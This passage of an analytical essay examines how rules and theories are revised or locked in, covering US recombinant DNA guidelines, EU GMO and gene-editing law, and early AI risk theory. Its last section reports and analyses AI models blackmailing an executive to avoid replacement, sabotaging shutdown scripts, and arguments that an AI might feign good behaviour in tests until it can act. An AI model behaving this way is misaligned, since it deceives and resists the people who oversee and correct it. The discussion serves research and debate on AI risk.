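The revision also made later changes easier. Anyone could propose one, and the NIH published each proposal at least thirty days before its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed it in public. The committee voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. Policy researchers call this planned adaptation, in which a rule comes with a duty to gather evidence and a set procedure for revising it. The NIH changed the guidelines about every three months until August 1982, the last revision that Talbot covers. From January 1980, scientists could do most work with K-12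 at P1, including the cloning of human DNA that had needed P3 or P4 in 1976.

The committee kept some controls. In 1981 two of its members, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee supported the proposal at first, but after public comments it voted in February 1982 to keep the guidelines compulsory for institutions that received NIH money. By 1983, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without a demonstrated case of harm.

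These changes were a correction in the sense used here, but a slightly slower one than they appear, since Anderson had presented evidence on K-12 at Asilomar nearly four years before the first big revision. The commissioned experiment also gets somewhat too much credit, since its results were published more than two months after that revision. The NIH may have known of early findings, but in 1978 it relied mainly on Falmouth and other expert meetings. The mouse tests mattered more for the exemptions that followed.

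It helped that Fredrickson could revise the guidelines without asking Congress. But that alone doesn't explain why they changed, since the air-raid multiplier wasn't law either and it lasted sixteen years. The NIH also had a committee that met regularly, a duty to review the rules every year, and thousands of scientists who wanted them changed. The scientists' influence is less reassuring, because they would have pushed to relax the rules even if the evidence for doing so had been weaker.

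### The laws that Congress did not pass

Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Most would have extended the NIH rules to private companies and made them legally binding. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted the health department to do it.

None of the sixteen bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Talbot attributes this only to "great disagreement" about their provisions. One dispute was over whether cities and states could set stricter rules than the federal government. Universities and scientific societies, led by the American Society for Microbiology, lobbied hard against a commission and against a patchwork of local laws. They could also cite new evidence from Falmouth and Cohen's report that bacteria could perform a similar kind of gene splicing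 themselves. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill in September 1977. In October, a signer of the 1974 letter wrote that he no longer thought the research could spread dangerous new organisms, and he opposed the House bill. A simpler proposal in 1978 also failed.

The defeat of the bills may have made the guidelines easier to relax, since under a law each change might have required a formal regulation that opponents could challenge in court. But a law would not necessarily have locked the rules in, because a commission could have eased its own rules, and the law could have required it to review them. The failure of the bills also meant that companies were not bound by the guidelines. From 1980 the NIH invited them to submit their work voluntarily, and many did. Several states and cities, including New York, Maryland and Berkeley, passed binding rules of their own, but American scientists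 avoided the kind of general law on modified organisms that Europe later adopted.

### Judging their own risk

Critics objected from the beginning that the scientists were judging a risk in which they had a stake. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter to Asilomar saying that their profession could not regulate the technology wisely alone. The group wanted the pause to continue until the public had a larger role. The participants never formally discussed the letter. Berg had chosen the final guest list, and apart from a few lawyers and the press, nearly everyone on it was a scientist.

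The committee that wrote the guidelines had a similar problem. Its original fourteen members were all scientists. One of them, David Hogness, was already cloning fruit-fly DNA. Another, Rowe, later helped to run the polyoma tests, so he was testing a risk he had helped to regulate. The NIH added two non-scientists in 1976 and enlarged the committee to 25 voting members in 1978. At least six of the 25 had to know about law, ethics, public health or related subjects.

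The historian Susan Wright made the more serious charge that scientists planned the risk tests partly for their political effect. Grist quotes the transcript of a planning meeting at which one participant worried that using known pathogens would be politically unwise, even though it made more scientific sense. Another called the task "molecular politics, not molecular biology". These remarks are good evidence that the scientists were thinking about public opinion, but weaker evidence that the polyoma results were wrong. Grist also repeats a claim that the team never published disturbing tumour results in a major journal. However, *Science* published the team's tumour tests in hamsters in September 1979, although the team may have left other results unpublished.

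Self-interest is also a poor explanation for the early rules, since the scientists had stopped their own work and then made it slower and more expensive. It could better explain the later relaxation, which by then both the evidence and their interests supported. One partial check came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT in 1976. It appointed a board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions.

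### Weapons and ethics

Asilomar's other weakness was its narrow scope. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory accidents and excluded biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, as Baltimore told the participants at the start. This was practical because 150 people had three and a half days to reach agreement, and they could test whether a bacterium survived in the gut but not whether somebody ought to change a human embryo. Berg later defended the choice on similar grounds.

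The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was expanding a secret biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make antibiotic-resistant strains of dangerous bacteria. The Berg letter had warned of a similar danger, but not of anyone creating it deliberately. Containment rules for American laboratories could not have prevented the Soviet work, and a frank discussion at Asilomar might not have either. But the conference taught many scientists to think of the risk as an accidental escape from a laboratory. Evidence that K-12 was harmless could correct their estimate of that risk, but it had no bearing on deliberate misuse.

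The fiftieth-anniversary meeting, *The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology*, returned to these subjects in February 2025. About 300 people gathered at the same conference centre, including ethicists, social scientists and security specialists as well as biologists. One of the five themes was pathogen research and biological weapons. Another was the use of organisms outside laboratories, where P and EK levels offer little protection. The participants drafted separate appeals on particular problems rather than seeking a single agreement as in 1975, and people could sign the ones they supported.

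## Genetically modified crops in European law

In 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a general law on genetically modified organisms, something the US Congress never did. European lawmakers chose process-based regulation, in which an organism needs approval because of how it was made. The alternative was product-based regulation, which requires approval because of an organism's traits or intended use. Europe made its first large exception for newer methods of plant breeding only in June 2026.

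### Process and product

The United States had taken the opposite approach in June 1986, when the White House published its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. Under the framework, existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests could also cover engineered organisms. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reviews maize that makes its own insecticide because the plant contains a pesticide. In practice, American regulation also depended partly on how a plant was made. The Department of Agriculture asked whether a developer had used DNA from a plant pest, including a soil bacterium that scientists often use to carry genes into plants. A developer who shot the same gene into the plant on tiny metal particles could avoid that review.

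*Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) defined a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genes had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural ...". It listed techniques that always count as genetic modification, starting with recombinant DNA, which the American laboratory guidelines had also singled out. The theory of risk behind the directive was that released organisms might multiply, cross borders and do irreversible damage, so the time to stop them was before release.

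This was a reasonable starting point, because no company had yet sold a genetically modified food crop and the method was a simple way to decide which plants needed a closer look. The method also determined only which plants had to go through the procedure. Regulators then examined each plant's traits and the place where it would grow.

The difficulty was mutagenesis, the deliberate causing of mutations. Since the late 1920s, plant breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals and kept the few useful mutants. According to Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GMOs, the Council could have left mutagenesis out of the definition, but it classed the technique as genetic modification and then exempted it, explaining that the directive should not apply to techniques with "a long safety record". That record consisted mostly of people eating the crops for decades without anyone noticing harm,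 since nobody had required breeders to look for it. Nearly thirty years later, the wording of the exemption determined how Europe would treat gene editing.

### What approval required

A company that wanted to sell a modified crop first had to test it in the field, moving to larger trials only if the earlier ones looked safe. It then sent a dossier to the authorities of one member state, covering questions such as whether the plant could pass genes to wild relatives and how it might affect harmless insects. Those authorities had 90 days to reject the application or recommend approval, and other governments then had 60 days to object, so an uncontested application could succeed in about five months.

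If a government objected and the authorities could not agree, a committee of national representatives voted, with larger countries having more votes. If the committee did not support approval, the decision went to national ministers. If the ministers did not act within three months, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was supposed to adopt its own proposal.

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced the first directive and kept its definition almost word for word. It made approval stricter by requiring companies to monitor their crops after putting them on sale and by limiting a first approval to a fixed period. Its stated objective included the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious risk before they have full proof of it. It also kept the exemption for mutagenesis, provided breeders did not use recombinant DNA.

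The definition was much harder to change than the American laboratory guidelines. Under the 1990 directive, the committee could update the requirements for dossiers and labels, but changing the definition or the list of exempt techniques required a new law.

### Scares, labels and opt-outs

In March 1996, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". That autumn the first shipments of genetically modified soya reached Europe from the United States. BSE gave people a good reason to doubt officials who called a food safe, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. Another scare followed in 1999, when Belgian farms unknowingly gave their chickens feed contaminated with dioxins.

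The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998, though no law required it to. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, announced that they would block new crops until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing them. Together they had enough votes to deny any application a majority. The Commission could eventually have approved crops over their objections, but it largely stopped putting applications to a vote. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay but did not decide whether the crops were safe. By then approvals had resumed, starting with a type of sweet maize in May 2004.

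The labelling rules that ended the halt also extended the process-based approach. From April 2004, food made from a modified crop needed a label even if it contained no detectable trace of the modification, such as highly refined soya oil. Sellers could leave off the label if modified material got in by accident and made up no more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Because laboratory tests often cannot show whether refined oil came from a modified crop, companies had to keep records along the whole supply chain. Many supermarkets had already removed modified ingredients from their own brands, and some traders paid farmers extra to keep conventional soya separate. These businesses had a reason to keep the distinction between production methods because they had invested in it. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed needed no label, and European farms went on importing large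 amounts of modified soya.

National governments also gained more power to refuse modified crops. Under the 1990 directive, a country could restrict an approved crop only if it had justifiable reasons to consider the crop a risk to health or the environment. Several countries banned crops on those grounds, and ministers voted to keep some of the bans even after EU scientific advisers had found no new evidence of risk. In 2015 the EU let countries opt out of growing modified crops for other reasons, such as farm policy or social and economic effects. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, soon did so. The only modified crop then grown commercially in the EU was an insect-resistant maize, which the EU had approved in 1998 and which was grown mainly in Spain.

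### The evidence on modified crops

The Commission had meanwhile been funding research on the risks. In *A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research* (2010), it drew on more than 130 projects over 25 years, involving more than 500 research groups, and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. The report was a collection of project summaries, not a systematic review of the published research.

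A US National Academies committee examined more than 900 publications for *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were more dangerous to human health than conventional ones. It also compared North America, where people had eaten these crops since the mid-1990s, with western Europe, where most people had eaten very little of them. Rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease and several other conditions did not diverge in a way that the crops could explain.

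That comparison is good evidence against a large and fairly quick effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one, because the two populations also differ in the rest of their diet, how much they smoke and how doctors diagnose them. The committee noted that many of the animal studies were small. Nearly all the crops on sale were also resistant to insects, tolerant of herbicides or both, so the results don't automatically apply to a plant with a quite different trait. The committee did find one kind of environmental harm. Farmers who relied heavily on a single herbicide with tolerant crops had encouraged resistant weeds, which had become a major agricultural problem.

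The Academies recommended choosing which crops to test based on their new traits rather than the breeding method. Two older cases show why. In the 1990s a seed company added a Brazil nut gene to soya to make it more nutritious. Tests in 1996 showed that the soya would probably cause reactions in people allergic to Brazil nuts, and the company never sold it. In the 1960s American breeders produced the Lenape potato by ordinary crossing, but growers had to abandon it because it contained too much of a natural toxin. Both methods produced a dangerous food, but European law would have required a GMO risk assessment only for the soya.

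### The ruling of 2018

Gene editing arrived after both directives. CRISPR, the best-known technique, dates from 2012 and uses an enzyme that scientists can direct to cut DNA at a chosen place. The cell often makes a small mistake when it repairs the cut. That mistake is a mutation, so developers could argue that the exemption for mutagenesis covered crops edited this way.

The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other groups challenged a French rule that exempted all mutagenesis, partly because breeders were using mutagenesis to make herbicide-tolerant crops. A French court sent the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-528/16. In January 2018 the EU court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, advised that the exemption could cover new methods as well as old ones.

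On 25 July 2018 the court read the exemption more narrowly. It held that mutagenesis was genetic modification under the directive's definition, and that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 had no such record. The court added that the risks of these newer methods might turn out to resemble those of moving genes between species, and that they could produce new varieties much faster than radiation could.

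This reading was plausible because the law gave the safety record as its reason for the exemption. But the judges were interpreting a text from 2001 and did not assess what scientists had since learned about edited plants. The ruling therefore provides little evidence about whether those plants are dangerous.

### One mutation made in two ways

Barley has a gene called *Mlo*, and plants in which it does not work can resist powdery mildew, a common fungal disease. Suppose that losing one particular letter of DNA disables the gene. (The deletion is invented, but breeders found resistant *Mlo* mutants with X-rays in the 1940s.)

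One breeder irradiates thousands of barley seeds, finds a disease-resistant plant missing one DNA letter in the gene *Mlo*, and crosses it with ordinary barley for several generations to remove other mutations. A second breeder uses CRISPR to cut the gene at the same spot, picks a plant that has lost the same letter, and removes the editing machinery by crossing. Both plants now have the same change in *Mlo*. The irradiated plant probably has more unintended mutations elsewhere, though CRISPR can also cut in the wrong place.

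After the ruling, the first breeder could register the barley like any other variety, while the second needed full approval as a GMO. The second breeder also had to supply a method for detecting the barley, which might be impossible. An inspector who found grain with the missing letter could not tell from the deletion which breeder had made it, and would have to rely on paperwork. European GMO laboratories confirmed in 2023 that they cannot distinguish plants with identical DNA by testing them.

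### The reform

In November 2019 national governments asked the Commission to study the consequences of the ruling. Its April 2021 study concluded that the GMO rules were not fit for plants made by some new genomic techniques (NGTs). The study covered targeted mutagenesis, such as the barley edit, and cisgenesis, which inserts DNA that breeders could also have introduced by crossing. The Commission proposed a new law on 5 July 2023. *EU Trilogue Opens Regulatory Pathway For Plants Developed Using New Genomic Techniques* (Sørensen, 2026) describes an intense dispute over patents before Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal in December 2025.

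Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions (Food Ingredients First, *NGT update*, 2026). The law entered into force on 16 July but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and edited plants remain under the old GMO rules until then (European Commission, 2026). Meanwhile, the Commission has to write the detailed requirements for applications, and it collected evidence for them until 28 September.

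The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. For targeted mutagenesis, each change may add or replace up to 20 letters of DNA, or delete any number. A protein-coding stretch can have no more than three such changes, and each copy of the genome no more than 20. Barley has two copies, so its limit is 40, and bread wheat has six, so its limit is 120. All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and still need GMO approval, though the data requirements are more flexible.

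The regulation puts any edited plant designed to tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide into category 2, however small the change. The effects on the barley, and on a similar plant with herbicide tolerance, are:

| How the breeder made the deletion | Approval | Label | Organic farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | No GMO approval | None as a GMO | Allowed |
| Editing, before 17 July 2028 | Full GMO approval | GMO label | Banned |
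| Editing, after that date | Check that it belongs in category 1 | On seed only | Banned |
| Editing for herbicide tolerance, after that date | GMO approval under category 2 | GMO label | Banned |

The new EU rules regulate crops partly by the process used to make them, although The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic* (2026) reports that they consider only the final plant. The regulation states that herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", but it imposes extra controls only on gene-edited ones, so a breeder who produces the same tolerance with radiation avoids them.

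The check for category 1 doesn't include a risk assessment either. France's food safety agency objected in 2023 that the proposed limits lacked a clear scientific basis and ignored what the changes do in the plant. Changing one DNA letter can matter more than a long deletion. The European Food Safety Authority replied in 2024 that conventionally bred plants already contain changes of the same kinds and numbers, so the risks should be similar. The comparison seems right, but it assumes that Europe's light regulation of conventional plants is adequate. Under the regulation, a category 1 food with a significantly altered composition would still need a safety assessment as a novel food.

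### Consumers, farms and patents

Supporters of the old law could answer that it was never only about safety. Some people want to know how breeders made their food, just as some want to know how farmers kept the hens that laid their eggs, and toxicology studies don't address that concern. Others worry about how the crops affect farming. The 2001 directive made room for such concerns by letting governments consider ethics and by calling for a Commission report on the social and economic effects of GMOs. If the law served these purposes, its survival doesn't show that Europe failed to learn about the risks.

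Patents are the most concrete of these concerns. Breeders can patent edited plants but not those produced only by crossing and selection. IFOAM Organics Europe, which represents organic producers, warned that this could concentrate control of the food system. Parliament rejected amendments that would have restricted the patents. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) lists weaker measures, including a duty to declare relevant patents and a voluntary code on fair licensing. The Commission must also assess the effects of patents one year after edited products reach the market.

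The reply explains the labels, the national opt-outs and the organic ban quite well. The new regulation bans category 1 plants from organic farming on the ground that their compatibility with organic principles needs more thought, not that they are dangerous. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the approval procedure. A reliable label is enough to let shoppers choose, without a toxicity study by the company. Expensive approvals may also increase the concentration in the seed industry that critics fear, since large companies can afford them more easily than small breeders.

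Under European law until 2015, a government that disliked modified crops for economic or cultural reasons usually had to object on the grounds of risk to health or the environment, so its votes are poor evidence of what its officials believed about safety. The 2015 opt-outs changed who could refuse a crop but not the assessment of its risk, so they were not a correction in the sense used here.

The 2026 reform is partly a correction. The regulation cites evidence about the safety of edited plants and the difficulty of detecting them, but it is also meant to make European farming more competitive. It will be somewhat easier to revise than the old directives, because the Commission can adjust the category 1 limits in response to new science unless Parliament or the national governments object. The Commission cannot do the same for the two excluded traits. The formal review will also be slow.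 If the first edited plant passes its check in late 2028, the Commission's first report will be due between 2031 and 2035, and a full evaluation two or three years later.

The reform excludes edited animals and microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026, *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU*). It also leaves unchanged the rules for transgenic crops, which contain genes from species they could not cross with. According to the regulation, there is "no indication" that those rules need adapting. Yet most of the evidence in the 2010 and 2016 reviews came from transgenic crops, which people had been growing and eating for years. The case for lock-in is stronger for transgenic crops than for edited plants, although public opposition may explain the lack of change at least as well as the difficulty of rewriting the law does.

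## Theories of AI risk in the research community

Europe's definition of a modified organism was hard to change because it was in a directive, but the early theory of AI risk had no legal force. A few writers developed it in essays, reports and blog posts before anyone had built the kind of machine they feared, and until recently most academics ignored them. But many leading AI safety researchers say those writings drew them into the field, so any mistakes in the writings could have spread widely.

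### An agent with a fixed goal

Concern about AI risk is older than the field that studies it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, by Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, traces the concern back to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The most influential version came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the theory to a wide audience.

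One theory of AI risk begins with an agent, a system that chooses whatever actions best serve some final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. For example, a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

Some intermediate steps would help with nearly any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave the example of a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources regardless of anyone's safety. The robot would not need to fear death to resist being turned off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) explained that it could not play chess while it was off.

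Suppose the robot expects to win V more games if it stays on, and there is a probability p that somebody will switch it off first. It can disable the switch, but this takes as long as winning c games. Leaving the switch alone gives it (1 − p)V expected wins, while disabling it gives V − c. It does better by disabling the switch whenever

pV > c

If V is 1,000 and c is 1, any chance above one in 1,000 is enough. But a robot that cares only about the game in progress has a V of 1, so it never gains by spending a game's worth of time on the switch. The argument therefore depends on goals that reach well into the future, as Bostrom stated. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a system will act on these tendencies unless something explicitly contradicts them.

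The theory also held that AI might improve itself very quickly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If one unit of improvement lets an AI find k more units, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 units, but if k is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and after fifty rounds the gain is more than a hundred times the first.

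| Value of k | Yudkowsky's name for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Gains die out, and life goes on mostly as before |
| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | Growth speeds up across the whole economy, with some time for people to react |
| Well above 1 | Intelligence explosion | One system improves itself far beyond human ability in a short time |

Yudkowsky defended the intelligence explosion scenario. He associated the middle scenario with the economist Robin Hanson, whose long debate with him was collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

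Finally, people might get only one chance to make AI safe. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) warned that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, so that people wouldn't destroy it. Good behaviour in tests would then not show that an AI was safe. They argued that people should intervene before anyone built such a system, so their institute set out to design a "Friendly AI" whose benevolent motives would survive self-improvement. They thought a global treaty restricting AI would be difficult to enforce.

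### Arguments without data

The people who proposed the theory knew they had very little evidence for it. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite and no statistics from which to calculate the odds. He thought the greatest danger was that people would "conclude too early that they understand" AI.

Yudkowsky based his case for fast AI self-improvement partly on human evolution. He argued that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so greater intelligence had not become drastically harder to produce. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and human evolution is a single example of a process very different from AI self-improvement.

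The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, points out that his defence of the thesis relies on a machine that *could* have stable, overwhelming final goals. That possibility counters the view that intelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show that companies are likely to build a machine with bad goals.

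Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI policy, says the wider case for concern rested on loose analogies, abstract arguments with ambiguous concepts, the behaviour of simple AI systems, and the one example of human evolution. He suggests that many risks look alarming at first and that closer study usually makes people worry less, so the worry remains when a risk is too hard to study. Researchers may therefore rank AI above climate change partly because they have no equivalent of a climate model for it. Garfinkel doesn't think this makes them irrational, since the same lack of clarity means nobody can rule the danger out.

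### What researchers have revised

Language models have changed the debate about whether machines would understand what people mean. In popular versions of the early theory, a machine followed an instruction literally, with terrible results. Models trained on human writing usually grasp the unstated parts of a request. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this made the problem of specifying human values look easier than Yudkowsky and others had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that the hard part was making it care about what they wanted.

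Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a machine that knows what its makers meant and pursues its programmed goal anyway. Bostrom also wrote in 2012 that a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than human-like values. So far, that claim looks wrong for language models. They pick up a rough imitation of human attitudes from text, while nobody knows how to give one a single permanent goal.

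The theory's account of how AI would arrive also needed revising. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues expected progress to depend more on new insights in software than on faster hardware. Much of the progress since then has come from training neural networks with far more data and computation, although better methods also helped. In his 2006 chapter Yudkowsky had compared early faith in such networks to alchemy. He underestimated what they could do, but he also warned that people might assemble a working AI without deeply understanding it, which fairly describes how companies train models now.

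### Blackmail and shutdown tests

Experiments partly support the claim about self-preservation. The best known is a 2025 test by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the company's account. Researchers gave a model control of an email account at a fictional company. The model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

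Anthropic ran versions of this test on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Blackmail almost disappeared when nobody threatened to replace the model and the company's plans did not conflict with the model's assigned goal. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, though in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking abilities.

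In this artificial scenario, the researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement and had made the affair hard to miss, so the model may have been completing an obvious story. However, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This is some evidence against the idea that it was just playing along, although what a model writes about its situation does not reliably show what drives its behaviour.

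Another pair of experiments separates two explanations more clearly. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, asked models to solve simple maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the program in 7 of 100. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then ran a similar test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model stopped resisting once they told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the same wording stopped o3 from resisting.

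If the models had a strong wish to survive, a clearer instruction should not have made so much difference. More likely, training had taught them to finish tasks, and the original instructions were ambiguous. But Omohundro's argument depends only on a goal that shutdown would interrupt, not on a wish to survive, and he expected the drives he described to give way when something explicitly contradicted them. The results fit his account quite well, but they give much less support to the idea of a machine that secretly plans around its own survival over months or years.

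### Claims that nobody can test yet

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Lawfare's review called the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

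Some critics call the theory unfalsifiable. *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* responds to one such criticism by arguing that the most advanced models can probably tell when people are testing them. A model that knows it cannot escape or take over has little reason to try, so researchers cannot safely create the conditions that matter most.

An AI that would turn on people once it could may behave perfectly in every test, and in that case clean tests are not evidence of safety. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that current training methods produce such an AI. Good behaviour in tests is equally likely whether or not they do, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it was for the count of German bombers, and no number of clean tests should change her estimate.

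She might instead think that a dangerous AI would sometimes slip. If the chance of a slip during testing is 60 per cent for a dangerous AI and 30 per cent for one that is not (both figures are invented), a slip doubles her odds and raises her estimate from 50 per cent to 67 per cent. A clean record multiplies her odds by 0.4/0.7 and lowers her estimate from 50 per cent to 36 per cent. Anyone who treats the blackmail results as evidence for the theory must therefore treat good behaviour as at least slight evidence against it.

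Fast self-improvement is easier to test in principle. Companies already use AI to help build its successors, but this does not show whether k is above 1, because they also spend more on computers and staff every year. Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side write down its growth curve and say which historical observations would refute it. That would be a good way to settle the argument if both sides did it before seeing the results.

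### The case for lock-in

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that the field bases its central assumption about AI on animals. Evolution shaped animals as single actors, each with one body to protect and a need to survive long enough to reproduce. AI systems have no such history, and engineers could organise them differently, for example as many separate services, each doing a limited job. He thinks AI safety researchers have mistaken what is possible for what is inevitable and neglected designs that might be safer.

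Drexler complains that the rational agent of the theory is itself an idealised human. Even without anger and ambition, it is still one actor with one lasting purpose. This criticism can seem unfair, because the early writers constantly warned against imagining AI as human. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. But he also partly conceded Drexler's point when he called the separation of ability from motive useful but anthropomorphic. A better reply to Drexler is that companies are building AI agents that pursue long tasks on their own because customers will pay for them, so systems like those in the theory may appear even without evolution.

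The field's choice of concepts may also be partly due to chance. Members of the community have discussed online how the subject would look if the first warnings had come from engineers working on existing software. It might have begun with verification and inputs designed to fool image classifiers, and paid less attention to idealised agents with goals written as mathematical functions. One participant thought potential critics kept quiet about the more technical ideas for fear of sounding stupid. But the participants struggled to find strong examples of lock-in in AI research, and noted that newcomers had already moved away from some of the founders' ideas.

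Money and training could make such early choices harder to reverse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving, has provided more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. It belongs to a small circle of like-minded donors that also funds MATS and ARENA, which train new researchers. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco area live, work and socialise together, and publish on their own forums instead of in journals. This pattern resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, because newcomers can more easily find a mentor, a grant and an audience if they choose a topic that is already popular.

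Insularity can also affect how researchers read their results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Ape researchers who hoped to find language gave too much weight to striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming seriously, but worry that a close-knit group that already expects rogue AI may make similar mistakes. Anthropic's report uses the kind of language they object to when it describes models that "intentionally choose harmful actions".

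All this makes lock-in more plausible but does not show that it has happened. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so its money has at least not prevented this criticism. The article describes a surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. One critic attributes the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. But the article also reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of this work, so even a popular subject can lose support.

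### Disagreement and changes of course

Researchers disagree more than the charge of groupthink suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Four thought a very fast leap to superhuman AI was likely, and one thought it unlikely. When asked about the field's mistakes, several named its insularity and reliance on theoretical arguments.

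The interviewer did not ask everyone every question, so the other eight may have had views on takeover. He chose people who already took the danger seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. For a paper published in 2025, Severin Field surveyed a broader group of 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for the idea that most goals lead to the same sub-goals. Most experts outside the community had therefore never come across a central part of its theory, rather than having considered and rejected it.

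*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, offers a rival account of the disaster, in which ordinary people slowly lose influence without any machine seizing power. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and buy things, and that this pressure would weaken if AI did most of the work. Because the danger in this theory comes from institutions and competition, making each AI obey its owner would not be enough to prevent it. The theory is also easier to check as events unfold, for example by tracking workers' share of national income, though many other factors affect that share.

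MIRI has changed course since 2010, when it aimed to develop Friendly AI and said it was not its job to predict whether things would go well or badly. In 2020 it announced that its main new line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 it made public persuasion and policy its priorities, because it thought research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time. *The Problem*, a later statement of its views, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected result is human extinction. MIRI now wants an international agreement to prevent that, though in 2010 it doubted that anyone could enforce one.

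This is partly a correction, since MIRI responded to evidence that its remedy was not working. But it changed only its view of where people could intervene. It kept much the same account of the harm and the mechanism, and became more confident in that account.

The case that the field as a whole is locked into its early theory is fairly weak. Language models turned out to be unlike the machines that theory described. Influential people in the field noticed because they work with these models every day, and most of them now study real systems instead of idealised agents. The case for lock-in is stronger for the belief that an AI may be hiding its aims and waiting to act on them, because almost any test result is consistent with that belief and so gives those who hold it little reason to reconsider.

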